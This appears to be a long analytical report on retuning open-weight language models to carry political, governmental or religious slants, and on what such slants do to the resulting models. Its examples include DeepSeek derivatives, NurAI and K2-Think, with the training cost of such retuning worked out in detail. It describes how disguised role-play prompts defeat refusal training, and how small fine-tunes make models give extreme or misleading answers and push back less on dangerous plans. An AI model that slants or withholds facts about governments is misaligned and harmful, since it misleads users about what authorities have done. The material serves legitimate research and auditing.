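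Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips. It said the model was "nearly 100% successful" at resisting common harmful requests, which it defined to include toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. When testers disguised the requests through role-play, invented scenarios or coded text, the success rate fell to 40%. The overall score was 83%, which Huawei said was 8% to 15% higher than the scores of rivals including the original R1. General performance fell by less than 1%.

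Huawei counted avoiding politically sensitive questions as a success, whereas Perplexity had counted it as a failure. Both developers tested their own models and reported near-perfect results with almost no loss of ability. Huawei's figures are harder to interpret because they combine political censorship with protections that most people would want, and Jackson reports that the tests covered 14 types of threat. A model that refused to help criminals but still discussed Tiananmen could score very well, although this is unlikely here because Huawei explicitly mentioned political content.

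In March 2025 the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom released its own retuned version of R1, also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 50,000 examples. Some covered topics such as discrimination and the infringement of rights, and others were ordinary reasoning problems, included to preserve the model's abilities. On a Chinese safety benchmark, the retuned models declined risky questions 18 percentage points more often than before.

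Before any retuning, Meta's Llama 3.3 declined 72% of the risky questions in "violation of values", one of the benchmark's five categories. Meta did not train Llama to uphold socialism, so many of these questions must be ones that an American company would also want its model to refuse. A high score therefore can't be read as a measure of loyalty to the Party.

### NurAI

The Malaysian company Zetrix AI, which runs the country's online government services, launched NurAI in August 2025 and advertises it as the first language model aligned with shariah, or Islamic law. According to Colville and colleagues, the company made NurAI by retuning DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, with technical help from DeepSeek's staff. The model draws on the work of Islamic scholars from Southeast Asia and answers in Arabic, Malay, Indonesian and English. Users can choose settings for Malaysia, Indonesia or an international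 audience.

Zetrix offers NurAI as an alternative to both Western and Chinese models, which it thinks often neglect Islamic values. But the company has close links with China. In April 2025 it set up a joint AI centre with a firm owned by the provincial government of Guangxi, in southern China.

Colville and colleagues asked NurAI sensitive questions in several languages, and usually repeated a question three times if they doubted the first answer. They divided the pro-Beijing answers into two kinds. In "hard propaganda", the model drops its usual style and gives a short, firm statement full of official slogans. "Soft propaganda" looks like a normal answer but leaves out criticism or surrounds it with the government's replies.

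NurAI gave a balanced answer to a question in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the question misspelled the phrase as "it's own country", NurAI replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Zetrix's changes apparently covered the correct spelling but not the misspelling, which brought back DeepSeek's original answer.

The language of the question also affected NurAI's answers, but not consistently. On some subjects that are sensitive in China, it gave the official line in English and a more balanced answer in Malay or Indonesian. But when asked in those two languages about China's international reputation, it gave only praise. When asked in them about China's human rights record, it listed the accusations alongside a Chinese claim that 120 countries supported China's policy. The only sources it showed were two Indonesian newspapers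 that have agreements with Chinese state media.

Some of NurAI's answers presented Beijing's position as a religious one. When a tester asked in Malay whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, NurAI replied that Muslims should not judge people hastily without knowing the real situation. It also treated support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle, Beijing's doctrine that Taiwan belongs to China.

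NurAI's advice to gay users is more obviously based on the religion it claims to represent. When asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's positions on gay rights, it emphasised how much gay people suffer. In Malay and Indonesian, it urged gay people to "turn towards Allah" and reform. The testers also posed as a gay person and asked, in English and Malay, how to protect their rights. NurAI replied that Islam did not permit this and recommended gradual repentance. It listed rights to education, work, healthcare and safety but left out freedom of expression and the right to protest.

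For a gay Muslim, this is a practical conflict between individual and communal claims. A Malaysian with internet access can ask another chatbot, but that may become harder in some settings if government bodies and religious institutions adopt NurAI, as Zetrix hopes.

Zetrix has not published NurAI's weights, so outsiders can test the model's answers but cannot tell how much they depend on training, a system prompt or documents the model looks up.

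### A UAE model on prisons in Yemen

Colville and colleagues tested one Gulf model with a known base. Their notes identify it as K2-Think, which a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They asked the model about human rights abuses in prisons that the UAE had run in Yemen, where *Al Jazeera* reported mass torture in 2018.

K2-Think gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it described the same information as unreliable, stressed that the UAE denied any wrongdoing and recommended that people investigate the allegations "objectively". Someone in the Gulf asking in Arabic would therefore learn less about their own region than someone asking in English.

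The researchers noticed that the Arabic answer used the same rhetoric as the Chinese government. They treat the case as an example of a country using a Chinese model for its own information control. That may be right, but the answers alone don't prove that anyone at the university intended it. Qwen may have learned to defend governments in general, including the UAE's, or the Arabic training text may have contained more official denials. Asking the original Qwen2.5 the same questions in Arabic would help to separate these explanations.

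There is less evidence about Russia. Colville and colleagues cite a Russian research firm's estimate that Chinese models are the most often deployed there, but that doesn't show that anyone has retuned them to promote the Kremlin's views.

### Two Indian versions of DeepSeek

India's government allowed companies to host DeepSeek's models in January 2025, despite having banned more than 300 Chinese apps. In February the China Media Project compared two Indian services with the original models, asking each question twice.

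Krutrim, the AI branch of the ride-hailing company Ola, offered the full R1. Its version answered sensitive questions about China in detail, but replied to every question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, including who he was, with "I'm sorry, but I do not have a fully formed response." The original R1 criticised India freely but avoided criticising China. Krutrim had also changed the answers about the disputed border between the two countries. The original answers firmly described the land as China's, while Krutrim's described it as claimed by both countries and partly occupied by each.

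Yotta advertised the other service, myShakti, as India's first "sovereign" chatbot, but it seems to have been an unaltered copy of a smaller DeepSeek model. It praised China's record in Xinjiang. On Demchok, part of the disputed border, it sometimes gave the territory to China and sometimes to India. It would also list criticisms of Modi, including his "authoritarian" style of leadership. Although it kept the Chinese model's political slant, it was the better of the two services for Indians who wanted to read about their own government's failings.

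Regulation may explain the difference. In March 2024, India's IT ministry told AI developers that their systems must not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. After complaints, an official said this applied only to large platforms, not start-ups. Krutrim belongs to a large company and Yotta was a young company, so Krutrim probably had more to fear from a critical answer about Modi.

It is less certain that Krutrim retuned the model. Its refusals are worded identically, which suggests that a filter blocks certain subjects before the model can answer. Such a filter would leave the weights unchanged. The China Media Project thinks the company adapted DeepSeek specifically, because Krutrim's home-built model answered a critical question about press freedom in India, but a filter on the DeepSeek service alone would produce the same pattern. Colville and colleagues later wrote that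 DeepSeek-based models from Indian companies would not discuss Modi's democratic record, but in the original test only one of the two companies' models refused.

### Adapting to a culture and adapting to a government

Governments and companies often use the same words, such as "sovereign" and "local values", for quite different changes to a model. Some developers mainly want a model to work in their language. Sunbird built its Sunflower model on Qwen to serve speakers of Ugandan languages, and Brazilian developers used Qwen for legal research. Others restrict what people can learn about their rulers, and many models do both.

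One way to tell cultural adaptation from following a government's line is to look at how a model treats facts about governments. Cultural adaptation changes a model's language, its local knowledge, or the customs and moral rules it applies, but people can still use the model to find out what public authorities have done. A model follows a government's line if it withholds or distorts facts about that government but would report similar facts about another. Testers can check this by asking matching questions about different countries, in more than one language, and comparing the retuned model's answers with its base model's.

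Krutrim's R1 clearly fails this test, because it discusses Xi's record but not Modi's. Its revised answer on the border passes because it reports both countries' claims, though it suits India better than the original answer did. K2-Think fails the test in Arabic.

NurAI has to be judged answer by answer. Explaining Islamic teaching to Muslims who asked for it is cultural adaptation, even where outsiders strongly disagree with the teaching. But on Xinjiang, NurAI follows the Chinese government's line, and users can't tell this from its Islamic label. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people, and Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy on their behalf. A model that reflected the concerns of Malaysian Muslims would be unlikely to defend Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs.

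The question about gay rights is the hardest to classify. NurAI could have explained that Islamic teaching, as its scholars understand it, forbids same-sex relationships, and then described what the law allows and where a person in danger could find help. That would have respected both the faith and the person asking. NurAI left out expression and protest, so a user who had asked about rights got an incomplete account. Colville and colleagues see this as serving the Malaysian state's definition of human rights. It could equally reflect the scholars' priorities. The test can't distinguish the two when the government and the religious establishment want the same thing.

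The test also applies regardless of who introduced the slant. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant, built a small model on Qwen2.5 to work well in Japanese. When Colville and colleagues asked it about human rights in Xinjiang, it presented both the allegations and Chinese denials, and in one reply it wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It wrote that Japan controls the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used the Japanese name, but called them Chinese when testers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu. Abeja almost certainly didn't want this slant, so the table lists the government that benefits separately from the slant's likely origin.

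| Model | Base model | Intended adaptation | Government whose line appears | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe (Huawei) | DeepSeek-R1 | Compliance with Chinese rules | China | Inherited, then strengthened |
| Krutrim's version | DeepSeek-R1 | Use in India | India | Added, perhaps by a filter |
| myShakti | A smaller DeepSeek model | Little or none | China | Inherited |
| K2-Think | Qwen2.5 | Unclear | UAE, in Arabic | Unclear |
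| NurAI | DeepSeek V3 | Islamic teaching and regional languages | China, perhaps Malaysia | Mostly inherited |
| Abeja's model | Qwen2.5 | Japanese | China | Inherited |

An inherited slant can mislead users as much as a deliberate one, but the remedies differ. Abeja could retrain its model once it knew of the problem, and would have good reason to, whereas Krutrim would have to risk offending its own government to correct its model.

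## How cheaply a model's politics can be changed, and what else changes

The computing for a small political retuning can cost less than a dollar. A company such as Abeja could easily afford enough to train away the slant its model inherited, and almost anyone could afford enough to add a slant. Writing good training examples and finding out what else the training has changed take far more time and money.

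### What a low-rank adapter trains

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another as the model processes text. Full fine-tuning can alter every number in a matrix. A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix *W* alone and adds a correction built from two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

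Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank *r* is 8. Then *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 8. *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and expands those 8 numbers into 4,096 adjustments. The setting α scales the adjustments. *B* normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

The full matrix contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. The adapter contains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. It is this small because its rank is 8, which also means the correction can depend on only eight combinations of the incoming numbers. A retuner who needs a larger change can raise the rank. At rank 64, the adapter would have 524,288 numbers.

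The biggest saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, to hold the weights and the values used to update them. Frozen weights need only 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and the adapter adds little to that, so the job fits on one chip.

### The computing bill

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. For 200 examples of 300 tokens each, with four passes through the data, the model processes 240,000 tokens. With 8 billion parameters, the total is

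6 × 8,000,000,000 × 240,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations of this kind per second. At 40% of that speed, the job would take 29 seconds. An adapter reduces the work by roughly a third, because training doesn't have to calculate changes to the frozen weights.

Real training is slower than this but still very cheap. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained 16 adapters for a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. All 16 took about 1.3 hours on one H100 chip, or roughly five minutes each. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, each adapter cost about 25 cents.

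Testing used far more computing than training. Graham and colleagues also ran 22 fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using about 3.2 million training tokens. Evaluating the results took 199 million. Most of the tokens the project used on OpenAI's models went to earlier versions that they discarded. A party would not test as thoroughly as researchers do, but it would have to do some testing to know what its assistant says about subjects outside its manifesto.

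Running a retuned model is a further expense. The anonymous project behind disinfozone's *kenosistron* used a rank-8 adapter to retune an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters on writing about politics, conspiracy and philosophy. Even a compressed copy takes up 81 gigabytes, and the documentation lists 128 gigabytes of memory as the practical minimum for running it. A builder who wants to serve thousands of people at once needs much more hardware and has to pay for it every month.

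### Rozado's models and PoliTune

Early political retuning used a lot of text. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to make RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT. Rozado trained the right-wing model on 31,848 passages, about 6.8 million tokens, including articles from *National Review*, extracts from books by Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and right-leaning answers written by GPT-3.5. The left-wing model was trained on 34,434 passages from sources such as *The Atlantic* and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

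After two passes through its training text, each model scored on its intended side in political tests. A third, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on a think tank's writings about combining left- and right-wing perspectives and scored closer to the centre. Rozado made all three through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI kept the weights, so these were not open-weight derivatives, and the company could have switched them off.

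Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, did something similar with open-weight models. They trained rank-16 adapters for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single Nvidia A40, a less powerful chip than the H100. They took right-wing posts from Truth Social and left-wing posts from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. They then used a larger Llama model to remove posts with no clear political content and to write, for each remaining post, an instruction that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-wing examples and 11,000 left-wing ones.

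Raw posts turned out to be poor training material. When the researchers asked a left-wing version of Mistral about its ideology, it called itself a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it". They therefore had the larger Llama model write two polished answers to each instruction, one for each party, and used direct preference optimisation to teach the smaller models which to prefer. For each pair, this method tries to reduce the following quantity:

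loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. The wanted answer is *y*₊ and the unwanted one is *y*₋. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Agiza and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method reacts to changes. If training doubles the probability of the Republican answer and halves that of the Democratic one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

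With 2,800 right-wing pairs and 2,300 left-wing pairs, the models wrote more fluently and still moved in the intended direction. They also learned more than political opinions. One instruction in the right-wing set asked how the model checks that its sources are credible. The preferred answer relied on Fox News, Breitbart and think tanks that "share my values", while the rejected answer recommended comparing several news outlets and consulting fact-checkers. Training on this pair penalises a good research habit because it appears in the other side's answer.

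### Models that stop declining to take sides

The models that people retune often refuse to take a political side. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, made left- and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and of a small open-weight Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They asked every version to respond in its own words to 105 statements, such as "Abortion should be illegal." Another model classified each reply as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal to take a position.

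| Model | Refusals before retuning | Left-wing version | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

Much of the effect was therefore on whether the models would give an opinion, as well as which one. The Political Compass Test cannot detect this, because it forces the original model to pick a side too. The experiment was also cheap. Wachter and colleagues spent less than $10 on OpenAI's service and used about 40 hours of chip time, although their Llama adapters were unusually large, with a parameter count equal to 27% of the model's own.

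A party may be happy for its model to lose this reticence on its campaign issues, but it has less reason to want the model to express new opinions on everything else.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues studied what happens to a model's views on subjects the training never mentions. They assembled 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced perspectives. For instance, the right-leaning answer on how to choose a tax base favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth. The answers are in dry academic prose, mention no parties or politicians, and defend positions that economists hold. All passed OpenAI's moderation check.

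The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4.1, one on each set of answers. GPT-4.1 isn't an open-weight model, so they repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 afterwards. They asked the copies about ten broad subjects, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste, and had a judge model rate every answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift on a subject is the average rating after training minus the average before it:

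Δ = *s̄*(fine-tuned) − *s̄*(original)

The right-leaning version, Econ-Right, shifted by an average of −0.20 across the ten subjects, and Econ-Left by +0.20. Econ-Right's largest shift was −0.32, on criminal justice. Even its answers about consumer preferences shifted by −0.18, while its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The pattern was nearly the same with three other judge models.

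Smaller and more practical datasets had similar effects. Training on right-leaning answers to 62 questions about business finance moved the model about 0.13 to the right, and left-leaning answers moved it about as far to the left. About 50 answers on workplace policy that emphasized diversity and inclusion moved it 0.15 to the left. A company could easily train on material like this without thinking of it as political.

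Graham and colleagues call the effect ideological generalisation. They tentatively suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then writes as that person on other subjects. One result suggests that simple word association plays some part. When asked to choose between port and starboard, Econ-Right picked starboard, the right-hand side of a ship, 58% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model.

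### Training compared with examples in a prompt

A builder can also put a few examples in a model's prompt (few-shot prompting) without changing its weights. Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers into GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on every topic. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects, the result depended on which political side the examples took.

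| Subject | Right: training | Right: five examples | Left: training | Left: five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of all ten subjects | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as an inexpensive preview of which way training will push a model. Their figures support this for left-leaning training but not for right-leaning training. Five left-leaning examples moved GPT-4.1 about three-quarters as far as training did. Five right-leaning examples barely moved it on average, and moved it left on criminal justice. A builder who relied on the preview would have wrongly expected Econ-Right to shift only on economics. GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, so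 five right-leaning examples may have been too few to overcome that.

### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also wrote two sets of 85 prompts that invite extreme views, one on hard-right subjects such as race science and antisemitism and the other on hard-left subjects such as revolutionary violence. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
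|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Music-Right | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music-Left | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Music-Right was trained on 100 short answers about musical taste that favour country music over hip-hop. The answers mention no policies, but the researchers chose them to suggest a conservative, working-class American. When asked about Jewish people, Music-Right wrote that they make up 40% of Congress, far above the true share. On a German voting-advice quiz, its answers matched the positions of the far-right AfD 89% of the time, up from 24% for the original model.

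The judge rated how firmly each reply resisted the extreme view, and each score is 1 minus that rating. A reply that merely declines with a brief explanation therefore still scores between 0.2 and 0.4. Econ-Right's 0.28 reflects many replies that resisted less firmly, as well as some bad answers, whereas Music-Right's 0.65 means that it often went along with the prompt.

Econ-Balanced also scored 0.28 on the hard-right prompts. This suggests that the right-leaning content of Econ-Right's training made no difference, and that any 200 dry academic answers might have weakened the model's tendency to push back. But when the researchers repeated the test with five replies to each prompt instead of three, Econ-Right scored 0.40, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and the original model 0.14, so the political content probably adds to a more general effect of fine-tuning. On the Political Compass Test, Econ-Balanced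 moved further right than Econ-Right on both axes, which is another reason for caution about attributing the changes to political content. This fits the earlier finding by Kamal and colleagues that neutral training text can shift a model's score.

In the experiment closest to what a party would do, Graham and colleagues trained one version on 147 questions and answers from the websites of three right-leaning think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation, and another on 92 from two left-leaning ones. Both versions moved in the expected direction, by 0.07 and 0.11. The share of strongly extreme replies to the extreme-views prompts rose from 0.4% to 24.7% for the right-wing version and to 5.1% for the left-wing one. Each result comes from a single training run without a balanced comparison, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, a party that trained a model only on its own respectable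 policy pages might get an assistant that embarrassed it with extreme replies.

### The effect on an open-weight model

The same training had a weaker effect on Gemma 3. Econ-Left's answers shifted by +0.09 and Econ-Right's by −0.04. The balanced version shifted by −0.06, further right than Econ-Right, so the free-text results don't show that right-leaning content moved Gemma to the right.

A second test, which used no judge model, gives better evidence. The models had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each of 159 questions. The original Gemma chose the left-wing answer 39% of the time, Econ-Balanced 32%, Econ-Right 21% and Econ-Left 46%. Music-Right chose it only 12% of the time. Training for longer or with a higher adapter rank increased the shift in free text, so a determined builder could probably shift a model's politics further than these adapters did.

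### Mixing in neutral data

Mixing ordinary examples in with the political ones reduces the spread, though not equally for both sides. Graham and colleagues retrained the two economics versions of GPT-4.1 after adding 200 ordinary questions and answers to each set, on subjects such as programming and everyday tasks. Econ-Left's average shift fell by half, to +0.10, and remained clear on all ten subjects. Econ-Right's fell to −0.02 and remained clear only on the environment and science. The original GPT-4.1 wrote the extra answers, which may have helped pull both versions back towards its left-leaning starting point.

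For a partisan builder, dilution is a useful way to keep a model's economic opinions from influencing its advice on other subjects. It has little downside, but the builder has to know the problem exists, and standard ability tests won't reveal it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every political version scored within one percentage point of the original's 94.6%.

Other checks did find damage. Graham and colleagues wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly each model pushed back. The original model scored 0.74. The version trained on right-leaning business advice scored 0.51, but Econ-Right, which was trained on academic answers, scored 0.82. The two retrained models had similar politics, so the drop depended on something else in the data, perhaps the confident, practical tone of the business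 advice.

Training also made some opinions less stable. In GPT-4.1's version of the forced-choice test, reversing the order of the two answers changed the original model's usual choice on 18% of questions, compared with 40% for Econ-Right and 4% for Econ-Left. So a model can move far to the right on average while its answer to a particular question depends on which option comes first.

### Fine-tuning compared with role-play

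A builder can also simply tell a model which side to take. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) compared this method with fine-tuning in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*. They instructed seven models to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. They also tested versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned on PoliTune's preference data, for a total of nine models. Mostagir and Reda had helped create PoliTune.

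The audit covers effectiveness, fairness, truthfulness and persuasiveness. Role-playing and fine-tuning both moved the models' politics. The original models started slightly left of centre, and fine-tuning overcame more of that lean, so the role-playing versions tended to end up further left than the fine-tuned ones, whichever side the models were meant to take.

As part of the effectiveness test, Korver and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' reasoning. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions on formal logic and logical fallacies that each version answered correctly.

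| Model | Original | Left-wing | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.6% | 45.0% | 26.6% |

Each question has four options, so the right-wing Mistral did barely better than guessing. The right-wing Llama scored almost as well as before retuning, which shows that political retuning need not ruin a model's logic. Korver and colleagues report no logic scores for the role-playing versions, so it is unclear whether role-play preserves logic any better.

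To test fairness, they described 40 imaginary Americans, changing only whether the person was liberal or conservative, and asked the models to continue each description. They compared how positive the continuations were. For the left-wing Mistral, the gap in favour of liberals was 32.5 percentage points with role-play but 12.5 with fine-tuning. For the right-wing Mistral, the gap in favour of conservatives was 25 points with role-play and 5 with fine-tuning. Llama's gaps were also smaller with fine-tuning.

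The models also wrote about famous politicians. When Llama played a left-wing character, its writing was much angrier about conservatives than about liberals. The gap was 4.2 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.7 when Llama was fine-tuned instead. For Mistral, the two methods produced about the same gap. Role-play may encourage hostility because an angry partisan is an easy character to play. The larger role-playing models were often among the most biased.

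Korver and colleagues tested the models on 259 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. The fine-tuned versions generally lost more accuracy than the role-playing ones, and the right-wing Mistral lost the most. On politically sensitive questions, though, the left-wing fine-tuned models did better than their role-playing counterparts. Nobody had checked the social media posts behind PoliTune's data for accuracy, so the errors may be due more to bad data than to fine-tuning itself.

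Korver and colleagues also found that more right-wing versions tended to make more errors on sensitive questions. Their alignment score runs from left to right and correlates at between −0.5 and −0.6 with accuracy on those questions. They describe this as a link between stronger political alignment and lower truthfulness, but the correlation doesn't show that strongly partisan versions of either kind did worse than mild ones.

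In a test of persuasiveness, 192 Americans said how far they agreed with statements about abortion regulation, healthcare and a carbon tax, before and after reading an argument from one of the models. Models that wrote more angrily about politicians also tended to change opinions more, with a correlation of 0.64. But each participant read only three arguments, spread over 18 versions of the models, so each version received about 32 ratings, too few to tell with any confidence whether fine-tuning or role-play was more persuasive.

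These results differ from what Graham and colleagues found with a written persona. When they told GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who emphasised market efficiency, it adopted an academic tone but changed its underlying politics less coherently than it did with few-shot examples. Korver and colleagues named the political side, and their role-playing models' politics shifted clearly. A builder who only wants a model to state a party's views can therefore achieve much of what they need with one plain sentence of instruction. Fine-tuning is more useful when the views have to stay in the weights after someone downloads the model.

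### From stated views to a useful partisan assistant

Several teams, working with many models, have found that changing what a model says about taxes or abortion now takes little work. None of these experiments was meant to produce an assistant that a party could responsibly give to its members. Such an assistant would have to argue for the party's values consistently, get its facts right, and still help with a tax form or a medical worry.

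Kenosistron uses a small adapter on a very capable base model, but according to its documentation, it invents "books, quotes, and authorities freely" and performs poorly as an ordinary assistant. Its makers accepted these flaws because they wanted a striking prose style. Even so, they spent many years compiling the training texts by hand. They also had to retrain a component that speeds up text generation by predicting one extra token at each step, because it was still predicting the original model's output.

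A more careful builder would start by changing the training examples. In the PoliTune pair about sources, the answers differ in both politics and research standards, and training cannot separate the two. If both answers cited the same evidence and differed only in values, the model would be less likely to associate accuracy with the other side. The builder would also need to mix in ordinary material, test the model on unrelated subjects, and train a balanced version for comparison.

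Most of the cost of retuning a model is paying for people's time. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to make R1 1776. Training the 8-billion-parameter model above on that many 300-token examples, with four passes through the data, would take one chip about an hour and a half. If a person spent two minutes checking each answer, it would take more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. A stronger model could do much of the checking for far less money, but the builder would then depend on someone else's model to check the facts.

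## Whether a base model's politics survive in its derivatives

Training a model on a party's views about tax and abortion may leave its answers about Taiwan unchanged. If a base model's answers persist on subjects the new training doesn't cover, assistants built for opposing parties could still agree on many subjects because they share a base.

Most research on this question concerns Chinese base models, whose official slant is strong enough to recognise in a derivative. A mild American slant would be much harder to trace.

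### How strong the slant is in Chinese base models

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The trade site iHLS reports that the agency asked 190 questions and got similar results in English and Chinese.

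Language mattered much more when the agency tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November. The agency scored each model by the average share of Party talking points it agreed with when asked about a sensitive subject. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a score of about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek-R1-0528, but 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. An average can hide a strong slant on a few subjects, which may be why the China Media Project found that answers from Kimi's published weights were so close to the official line on Xinjiang and Taiwan.

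NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", so results from other testers are useful. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the opposite language pattern. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator who also teaches at a university, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. A later Kimi model passed two questions in Chinese and one in English, and DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko suspects that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers. But ten questions are too few to show that, and the scoring fails any answer containing phrases such as "One China principle", apparently even if the answer attributes the phrase to Beijing.

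*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gives models tasks instead of questions. In one part, the researchers asked 19 models in English to write social media posts promoting 50 harmless political statements, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded statements critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post without weakening the statement.

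| Model | Country of developer | Harmless statements | Statements critical of China | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 97% | 97% | 0 |

Part of Kimi K3's drop in compliance comes from a filter on Moonshot's servers, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. A derivative running elsewhere would not have that filter. Even without the blocked prompts, Kimi would have complied only about a third of the time. GLM 5.2, also from a Chinese developer, complied with the two sets at almost the same rate, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to what a derivative might inherit.

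Chinese models are also more cautious about political activity inside China than about the same activity elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with lawful, peaceful politics, such as organising a petition. The versions set in China and abroad differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China and 24% of those set abroad. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. The Chinese models refused requests to organise people much more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed activity supported the government.

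When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often deflected instead of refusing outright, either sending the user to official channels or hedging so heavily that the answer was little help. Deflections made up 23% of the Chinese-language answers to political requests but only 2% of the English ones, so a researcher who counts only outright refusals would miss many of them. The experiment also can't separate the effects of a model's weights from those of a company's filters.

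### Political features inside the models

Some researchers have looked for the slant inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers, called features, correspond to recognisable ideas. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a program to find features that one model has and another lacks. They could then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answers changed.

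Researchers who compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. By default, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it.

Llama had a corresponding feature for American exceptionalism, but it was less active than the Chinese one. Llama normally gave a balanced answer to the test question and asserted American superiority only when the researchers strengthened the feature. Weakening it had no clear effect. The researchers found the Chinese feature in all five training runs of their program and the American one in four.

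Jiralerspong and Bricken found another Party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a derivative that DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B on the output of its own R1 model. The slant could have survived from Qwen's weights or come from DeepSeek's training. Their result doesn't show which, and they make no claim about where any of the features came from.

There is some evidence that an American base model's politics survive too. GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, and Graham and colleagues' diluted economics training still moved it to the left but barely to the right.

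### Abeja and other models built on Chinese weights

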